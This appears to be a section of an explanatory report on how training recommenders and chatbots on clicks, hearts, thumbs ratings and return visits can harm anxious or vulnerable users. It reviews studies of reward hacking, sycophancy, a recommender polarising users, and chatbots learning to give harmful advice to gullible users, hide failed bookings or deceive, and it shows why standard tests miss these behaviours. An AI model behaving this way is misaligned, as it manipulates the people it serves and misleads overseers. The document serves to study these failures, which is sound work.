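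In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong", "bad" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These effects are small. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, and one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%. Other differences in wording could matter much more. In one experiment, four headlines that all contained a negative word had click rates ranging from 0.66% to 1.10%.

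Robertson and colleagues then looked at particular emotions, having predicted that words for fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Sadness words did, and anger words had no clear effect. Fear words made people on this site slightly less likely to click. The odds of a click fell by 0.7% when the share of fear words in a headline rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically differ. An assessor therefore can't assume that fear raises engagement just because negativity does.

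The result relies on a word list, which can identify "terror" in a headline but doesn't measure whether any reader felt it. The data also contain only totals for each headline, so a few anxious readers might have clicked on every frightening one while everyone else scrolled past. And Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so frightening headlines may have put off its readers more than most.

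Sharing may work differently from clicking. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing, and suggest that people click in private on what interests them but consider how it will look to others when they share. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* also reports more sharing of negative news, though negative news isn't always frightening. If the difference holds for fear, a site that ranks stories by clicks would show fewer frightening headlines than one that ranks them by shares, even with the same readers. Facebook's weight of 30 on resharing would then have mattered a great deal.

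In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023 to find out what a complete ranking system promotes. At about that time, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would linger on a post for two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from the accounts each user followed. Participants rated all the posts, usually in mixed order, without being told which list they came from.

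The ranked posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23. They also made readers feel angrier (by 0.27), more anxious (by 0.12) and happier (by 0.12). The difference in readers' anxiety is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked post would make its reader more anxious than a random recent post about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The algorithm seems to have favoured emotional posts in general, and angry ones most of all.

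Before the study, the researchers expected ranked posts to leave people happier and less anxious, because platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back, but they were wrong about the anxiety.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. They preferred the ranked posts by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and they liked the ranked political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time on the site was clearly a poor proxy here for what users said they wanted.

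Milli and colleagues also tried a different reward. They scored each person's ratings of roughly twenty posts as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and readers felt happier with it. However, much of the drop in political hostility came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The method also had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so it might produce a different result on a platform with millions of posts.

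The audit shows that Twitter's algorithm selected more anxious posts, but their anxiety may not be the reason. An anxious post about an election is often angry too, and the algorithm may have selected it for the anger. Ranking matched posts that differ only in how frightening they are could separate the two effects. The audit also covered a single moment. The ranked feed influences whom people follow, so it had probably shaped the list of recent posts as well.

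### Meta's training on heart reactions

Developers usually get a chatbot's reward from paid reviewers who compare answers according to written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta added the reactions of ordinary users. Users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and do so on about 0.1% of messages.

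The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predict return visits. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot will both leave hearts and come back. Still, choosing hearts for this reason makes training on them also an indirect attempt to train on return visits.

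One reaction in a thousand is too few to train on directly, so the team built a second model to predict the reward, called a reward model, from a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart. It scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes lowered the scores of replies that rightly refused a request, because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal.

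The chatbot wrote four replies to each training prompt, the program picked the one with the best score, and training made similar replies more likely. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, then gave each at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
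|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for helpfulness and safety | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, though the smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, and both versions did worse on safety than the one trained without hearts.

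The last row of the table shows an unplanned failure. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The most heavily trained version began to overuse phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and it said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The team had picked a signal correlated with return visits, but training on it produced a chatbot that steered conversations toward an end. An assessor therefore can't predict a product's behaviour from the name of its reward.

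The change in tone is more relevant to fear than the goodbyes are. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In one example, a user says that the day is going badly, and two replies offer sympathy and invite the user to talk. The reply with the lower predicted score ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the other ends by promising that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help. The higher-scoring reply is kind and may be the better one, but a reward of this sort would also favour soothing the person who asks about a mole every evening, whether or not it helps her.

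Han and colleagues did not measure fear or relief. They also report averages, which can't show whether a model treats the most easily pleased people differently, as one did in an experiment with simulated users.

The team also recommends using its reward model, together with other checks, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. In live tests of ten earlier versions, none of them trained on hearts, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. Hearts could therefore influence a chatbot that had never trained on them. The researchers hope to apply the method to longer-term measures such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

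### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes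 favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish results from models trained with and without each change. Thumbs feedback therefore probably contributed, but its effect hasn't been isolated. OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, presents thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, while the later one describes an additional signal new to this update. An assessor would want to know what role thumbs feedback had played before April.

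Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, where a company gives it to some users and compares them with the rest. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. Managers chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

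The A/B test couldn't have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. A model that flatters people will do well when the company asks them whether they like it. To detect harm, an assessor needs at least one measure that the training signal doesn't influence, such as an expert's judgment of whether the advice was sound.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to a chatbot in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when user tests look good. In its first account it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give much more weight to long-term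 satisfaction. It did not explain how it would measure that. If it counts return visits, a person who comes back every evening with the same worry would be scored as very satisfied.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI mentions "positive signals" from users and lists usage patterns among the things it measures in such tests, but it doesn't say that return visits decided the matter. The two accounts are compatible, but the difference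 matters to an assessor because rewarding a model when users like its pleasant answers is different from rewarding it when they return, and fear could affect the two rewards in different ways.

### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI has made the most specific promise. In January 2026, as it prepared to introduce advertising, it wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

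Time is only one measure of engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who asks about a mole for two minutes every evening spends only an hour a month with the chatbot but counts as a daily user, so a promise about time does not help her.

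The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that returning users remain a key measure of success at OpenAI. In a February 2026 essay carried by DT Next, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig cites reports that the company already optimises for daily active users. She infers that it likely does so by making the model more flattering. OpenAI has confirmed that it tracks return visits, but not that it trains on them.

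Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to care how much people use its chatbot. According to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the pledge about time is the hardest of OpenAI's advertising promises to keep. By August 2026, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most campaigns either paid by the click or used bidding that optimises for outcomes. So some part of the product is now rewarded for clicks, even if clicks don't influence the answers. An assessor should examine the system that picks the advertisements separately from the chatbot, because OpenAI's promise that advertisements won't affect the answers doesn't cover that system.

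Hitzig notes that Anthropic says it will never run advertisements in its chatbot, Claude. That removes one motive for keeping people talking, but a company that sells subscriptions also benefits when customers come back, and a ban on advertisements doesn't reveal which signals enter training. Meta's paper on heart reactions is more useful on this point than any of the promises, because it names the signal, gives its weight and reports what got worse. An assessor could ask every developer for the same three things, and also whether it has ever withheld a version from the public because that version made people come back too often.

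## How training on approval can single out vulnerable users

Meta's averages for its chatbot trained on heart reactions don't show whether it treated a few people badly. Training on approval can produce such unequal treatment without anyone planning it.

### Gaining by changing people

A system trained on people's reactions can increase its reward in the same ways that a waiter can earn more in tips. The waiter can serve people better, but he can also keep refilling their glasses until they feel generous, or be so rude to bad tippers that they never come back. If he notices which guests tip for flattery, he can flatter them and be honest with everyone else. The system can do the equivalent because its reward depends only on the reaction, regardless of how the system obtained it. If a reply happens to change people in a way that brings in more approval, training makes similar replies more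 common.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that its developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by learning to predict its existing users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. For instance, inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away and change what those who stay click on.

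Training a recommender to count only the next click doesn't reliably stop it from changing its users, even though the benefits of changing someone usually come later. Krueger and colleagues trained several recommenders side by side on simulated users, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. The replacement was based on results over a longer period, so it favoured any recommender that happened to have changed its users in ways that improved its later results. With replacement, the users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, although the measure of success was the same. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it can't show how easily real readers change. But companies make the same kind of selection when they choose which version to release.

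### A recommender that polarised its readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender that planned further ahead. The paper says a recommender exploits "user tampering" when it has learned to recommend something it would not have learned to recommend if its choices didn't affect people's later preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other article. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule, loosely based on research into social media, that articles from the opposing side make people keener on their own side's articles.

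The recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of users they were. It then switched to right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way of polarising centrist users, so it mostly showed them centrist articles throughout and changed only the users who would click more as a result.

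The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and they say their model is far simpler than a real platform. More surprisingly, a cruder recommender got about as many clicks as the trained one by choosing at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Repeated training runs still arrived at the polarising strategy. An assessor therefore can't assume that training will find a harmless strategy just because one exists that performs almost as well.

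### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

The flattering waiter only has to recognise the guests who already respond to flattery; he doesn't need to change anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to do the same. They call a user gameable if responses that harm the user can lead to positive feedback.

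The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, Llama replied to a sample of these, and a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Training made Llama more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-down. The next round began with the updated model.

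The team did this in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
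| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

All the users in these runs were gameable. Before training, Llama behaved well in nearly all the situations, except for some in the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model found the harmful replies only through random variation in its output, so the researchers had not been sure that the behaviour would appear.

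### When only 2% of users are gameable

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every therapy user to be gameable, since many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement they know is bad for them. They therefore included both gameable and non-gameable users. Each opening situation came with background notes, like those a chatbot with memory might keep, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The simulated ratings differed in line with these descriptions.

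Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

In one published example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks a model trained with 10% gameable users whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When the notes describe him as heavily dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model tells him to take it. His message and the rest of his profile stay the same, but when the notes instead describe him as willing to look at what his addiction is doing to his family, the model praises him for staying clean and suggests other ways of coping.

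The researchers had this model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though in the restaurant owner's case it also mentioned keeping him coming back. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced an answer, so it is weak evidence that the model was following a plan.

### Why the selective policy wins

A hypothetical chatbot service has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are gameable. If the chatbot never gives harmful replies, 60% of each group approve. Harmful replies would raise approval to 90% among the 200 gameable users but cut it to 40% among the other 9,800.

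| Policy | Approvals from the 200 | Approvals from the 9,800 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful replies | 120 | 5,880 | 60.0% |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 180 | 3,920 | 41.0% |
| Harmful replies to the 200 only | 180 | 5,880 | 60.6% |

Giving harmful replies to everyone reduces approval by a third. Giving them only to the 200 gains 60 thumbs-ups compared with giving none. That gain is so small that a company comparing two versions on 10,000 users each could easily mistake it for chance. Over many rounds of training, the model can still learn to target these users, because harmful replies get clearly better ratings among people described as dependent in their notes.

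This assumes that the system recognises the 200 perfectly. Suppose instead that it can only estimate the probability p that a particular user is gameable. A harmful reply then has this chance of approval:

0.9 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

This is higher than 0.6 only if p is above 0.4. Since only 2% of users are gameable, the system needs a strong clue. If two thirds of gameable users and only 2% of the others wrote a certain phrase, then out of 10,000 users, about 133 gameable users and 196 others would write it. Someone who wrote it would have a 40% chance of being gameable, which is about the break-even point. A direct statement of dependence might be a strong enough clue, but a vague personality score would not be.

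Williams and colleagues tried several other clues, because telling a model that someone is gullible almost tells it whom to target. In one test the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible users. In another, the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled to tell the users apart when it had to reply at once, but did so easily when the conversation had two exchanges.

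Williams and colleagues also gave conversations with gameable and other users identical openings, so that only the user's later messages could reveal the difference. The model then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so it treated the groups differently but made many mistakes. These extra tests used equal numbers of gameable and other users. Recognizing gameable users is much harder when they make up only 2% of the total, and the researchers expect the rates of harmful replies to depend on that proportion.

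When paid reviewers rate a model's answers, the model usually has no information about the person judging them. It can learn tricks that work on reviewers in general, but it can't tailor them to one person. A user's messages and stored history make tailoring possible, and companies need the same information for useful personalisation.

### Two attempts to prevent it

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round by adding examples of good and bad replies from two public collections to the user feedback. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the model's behaviour in the therapy setting improved little. One likely reason is that the gameable users still approved of harmful replies, so training still rewarded those replies.

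Their other approach was to filter the feedback. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. The team tried a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried counting the rejected replies as thumbs-downs instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

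In the booking setting, filtering largely stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to steer people away from booking, for example by casting doubt on the trip. A traveller will discover a false confirmation at the airport, but someone who has decided to stay at home may never find out that the tool failed. The judge let many of these conversations through, although it could see the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

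Filtering failed differently in the therapy setting. The judge did recognise the worst conversations there, and those it let through were much milder, but the model still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. A judge's ability to spot bad conversations therefore does not show that training on the rest is safe.

### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also tested the trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether the model gives kinder feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claims to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

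The scores often hardly moved, even for models trained only on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. None of these tests includes a dependent person asking whether to relapse, so they rarely present the clue that sets off the harmful behaviour. Averaging would also hide the problem in a more relevant test. If 2% of the test users were gameable and the model harmed all of them, it would still behave well 98% of the time.

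The behaviour carried over to some other situations. For instance, the model trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The tests' failure therefore can't be explained by the models having merely memorised their training conversations.

Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but left most of the harm in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that adding the data had solved the problem.

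### Simulated users, small models and short conversations

The study's most serious weakness is that its users were language models, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of harmful replies. The study shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist and give themselves away, but not how many real people would approve of such replies. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, and argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users behave this way.

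Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could skew the result in either direction. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that chatbots were more sycophantic than the real people they talked to but less sycophantic than simulated users, which could make approval too easy to win in a simulation. But real users and chatbots also tended to make each other more sycophantic as the conversation went on, whereas a chatbot became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. A simulation could therefore miss some of the escalation that happens between a chatbot and a real person.

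*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, gives some reason to think the choice of simulator matters less. Each of three assistants had much the same sycophancy rate whichever of three language models played the user, with one assistant's rate staying between 38% and 42%. But failures on the benchmark's other measure, such as responding coldly to someone's distress, rose steeply when a stronger model played the user. The simulated users were all language models, and *FIGS* tested finished assistants but did not train them on those users' reactions.

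Williams and colleagues cite some related evidence from real people. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. The stakes were lower and the evaluators were not vulnerable users, so the experiment is better evidence that training on approval can teach models to mislead people than that it can teach them to single out vulnerable users.

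*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) suggests that even 2% of users can influence training enough to matter, at least in deliberate attacks. It found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

The models were small. The 2% result comes from Llama, but harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Llama. A larger model may be better at recognising dependent users, but its safety training may also be harder to undo, and it's not clear from the study which matters more.

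The study also doesn't confirm the theory about planning ahead. The therapy conversations consisted of a single reply, and the other settings had at most two exchanges. When the researchers optimised over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly above the level in short conversations. They attribute this to their training method and predict that better methods would make manipulation more effective. The experiments show that a system can exploit an existing weakness without planning far ahead, but they didn't test whether a system can make someone more dependent over several weeks.

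### What later work adds

The most direct follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), reproduced a similar pattern of targeting when the model could see the relevant user traits. But users' goals are usually hidden when developers train chatbots to be empathetic, according to the paper. If the model can't tell who is looking for validation, theory predicts that it will settle on a compromise between the different kinds of user. The model then becomes more willing to endorse everyone's behaviour. The 2024 result therefore seems to hold when a chatbot can see the right clues, but it shouldn't be taken as the normal outcome of training on approval.

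Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, ran a similar experiment with therapy chats and a slightly newer Llama model. They varied the share of "biased" simulated users, trained the model on the best-rated chats, and then gave it a general test of deception. The untrained model was deceptive in 26.9% of cases.

| Share of biased users | Deception after training |
|---|---|
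| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the increase at a 10% share, but the figure is lower at 20%, so these small differences may be largely noise. The increase at higher shares is more convincing. It also suggests that dishonesty can spread beyond the users who reward it. In the 2024 study, by contrast, most people saw a well-behaved chatbot.

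In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figures don't show whether the models singled anyone out, but they add to the evidence that training for an audience's approval can produce deception.

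The best evidence on how real people rate such replies comes from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and often regretted it, received them at a rate well below average. So at least some users seem to approve of replies that may harm them, as long as they haven't noticed the harm. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody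 knows how these users would have rated a better answer.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and risky conversations were more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. This fits with a small group of users faring worse, but it doesn't show that training on approval was the cause, because vulnerable people may bring Claude harder problems.

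Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke risky replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't much change how often replies were risky. Developers who use a reward like this are therefore less exposed to the problem than those who train directly on users' thumbs ratings, but the reward doesn't correct it.

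### From gullibility to fear

Williams and colleagues studied dependence and gullibility but didn't measure fear. The therapy users in their study struggled with problems such as gambling, smoking, overspending and anger. Whether the result applies to frightened people depends on how they rate replies and on what their messages reveal.

For training on approval to harm frightened users, they would have to prefer a harmful reply to a good one. They probably wouldn't prefer an alarming reply from a chatbot, since few people give a thumbs-up for being scared, although a feed trained on viewing time might still promote alarming posts. They could easily prefer a reassuring one. Someone who asks about a mole every evening may well prefer "it's nothing" to a suggestion that she see a doctor once and then stop asking.

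The system would also need to recognise her, which is easy because she states her worry outright. This kind of training can only strengthen replies the model already produces, so the model must sometimes give the soothing reply. Chatbots comfort people all the time, whereas Llama had to endorse methamphetamine by chance before training could reinforce it. Because comforting replies are so common, a judge looking for harmful ones would be unlikely to remove a kind sentence about a mole.

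However, a chatbot may learn to reassure users without targeting the anxious ones. Suppose a soothing reply raises approval from 60% to 90% among anxious users and from 60% to 65% among everyone else. Approval is then highest when the chatbot soothes everyone, and identifying the anxious users would not raise it further. An assessor who compared the chatbot's replies to anxious and calm users would find no difference, even if the reassurance harmed only the anxious ones.

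## How repeated reassurance can keep a fear alive

A reassuring reply can be kind and accurate and still harm an anxious person if the relief teaches her to ask again. Clinicians know this pattern best from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which affects 1% to 3% of people. Someone with OCD has unwanted, distressing thoughts, called obsessions, and performs compulsions to relieve the distress. Washing and checking are the best-known compulsions, but many people with OCD also repeatedly ask others to confirm that nothing terrible has happened. People with health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill, often do the same.

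### The cycle

A man with OCD is lying in bed when he starts to worry that he may have left the stove on. He asks his wife, who says she saw him turn it off, and he feels better. Twenty minutes later he starts to wonder whether she was really looking. Asking eased his worry last time, so he now feels a stronger urge to ask again.

Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. A driver learns to fasten her seat belt in the same way, because doing so silences the warning chime. The chime then stays off, but the man's doubt comes back. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that many people begin to doubt whether the reassurance was genuine. They then ask for more, which strains the relationship and makes the answers worse.

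Reassurance seems to bring relief more dependably in OCD than in health anxiety. In interviews for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, all the patients with OCD said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Relief therefore can't be the only reason people keep asking about symptoms. Someone who feels no better has little reason to give a chatbot a thumbs-up, but she may still come back the next day. A chatbot trained on return visits could then be rewarded for reassuring her, even though one trained on approval would not be.

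### Why exposure therapy withholds reassurance

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, a kind of exposure therapy. The patient faces whatever sets off the fear without performing the compulsion. The man with the stove might cook breakfast, leave for work and not ask anyone whether he turned it off.

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains why he has to go without an answer. According to current theory, exposure builds a link in his mind between the stove and safety, which competes with the link between the stove and a fire but doesn't erase it. He forms the new link by predicting a disaster, staying uncertain for long enough, and finding that the disaster didn't happen. Coming home to an intact house after a day of doubt shows him that his prediction was wrong, but it teaches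 him very little if his wife has already texted him that the stove is off.

Therapists therefore often work with the family too. When relatives answer the same questions every day, the patient's symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. Zaboski and colleagues call the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that let a patient learn "therapeutic friction". They add that friction isn't good in itself, and that a household where nobody ever answered a question wouldn't be ideal.

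### How a chatbot fits the cycle

The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude noticed the pattern among patients at Stanford's OCD clinic. *A transdiagnostic model for how general purpose AI chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders* (Aboujaoude and Ashley Golden, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) describes a process common to several disorders. Aboujaoude told Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* that a partner who hears the stove question three or four times will eventually stop answering, and that the person asking will start to feel embarrassed. A chatbot keeps answering, and the person has nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. The relief is immediate but fades, and when the doubt returns, only the same instant relief will calm it.

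Aboujaoude also describes a perfectionist who used to spend three or four hours planning each business trip. With a chatbot that can always suggest a better connection, planning now takes 10 to 12 hours.

Zaboski and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's reassurance may be stronger than a person's. They compare it to an experiment in which herring gull chicks pecked more vigorously at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A relative might say "I think so" and return to what they were doing. A chatbot answers within seconds, often without hesitation, and the user can rephrase the question until the answer fits the exact doubt. If the chatbot is also sycophantic, it may go along with an irrational fear. For example, if a user asks about catching HIV from a door handle, it might list unlikely ways this could happen in the same even tone as its reassurance.

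Shame may also draw people to chatbots. The psychologist Jordan Karr, who specialises in OCD, cites research suggesting that people tend to seek reassurance from others when they want emotional support, and online when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. Someone too ashamed to ask a friend whether a violent thought makes him a monster can ask a chatbot instead. According to Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, chatbots are particularly likely to reassure people when the subject is taboo.

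These concerns don't apply equally to every product. Zaboski and colleagues note that a chatbot that hedges its answers gives users less certainty and so, by their own theory, should do less harm. Companies can also change a chatbot's behaviour without notice. But a company that trains on users' ratings still has a reason to keep its chatbot comforting.

### Ten evenings with the same question

Suppose the woman who asks a chatbot about her mole every evening has already seen a doctor, who found nothing wrong with it. She still worries, and on the first evening her fear is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

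One chatbot reassures her that the mole is definitely harmless. Her fear drops at once from 6 to 2, but by the next evening it is back at 6.

Another chatbot helps her bear the uncertainty. It reminds her that the doctor has answered the question, admits that nobody can be completely certain, and suggests that she leave the matter alone for tonight. Her fear drops by only 1 point. But each night that she spends without certainty, and without anything bad happening, makes her fear 15% lower the next evening:

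fear on evening n = 6 × 0.85<sup>n−1</sup>

Once her fear is below 3, she doesn't ask. When she does ask, she gives the reply one star, plus another for each point of immediate relief, up to five stars.

| Evening | Soothing chatbot: fear before and after | Stars | Other chatbot: fear before and after | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5 | 6.0, then 5.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5 | 5.1, then 4.1 | 2 |
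| 5 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5 | 3.1, then 2.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5 | 2.7, doesn't ask | none |
| 10 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5 | 1.4, doesn't ask | none |

The soothing chatbot gets ten five-star ratings, while the other gets five two-star ratings and half as many visits. A company that judged them by ratings or visits would therefore choose the soothing one. But on the tenth evening the user's fear is 6 with the soothing chatbot and 1.4 with the other, so a clinician who judged them by that fear would choose the second. From the eighth evening on, the user is calmer with the second chatbot, without asking it anything, than she would be right after a soothing reply from the first.

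Right after the first reply, her fear is 2 with the soothing chatbot and 5 with the other, so a test that measured only her fear at that point would favour the soothing chatbot, just as star ratings do. A measurement the next evening, taken before she asks again, would show the reverse order.

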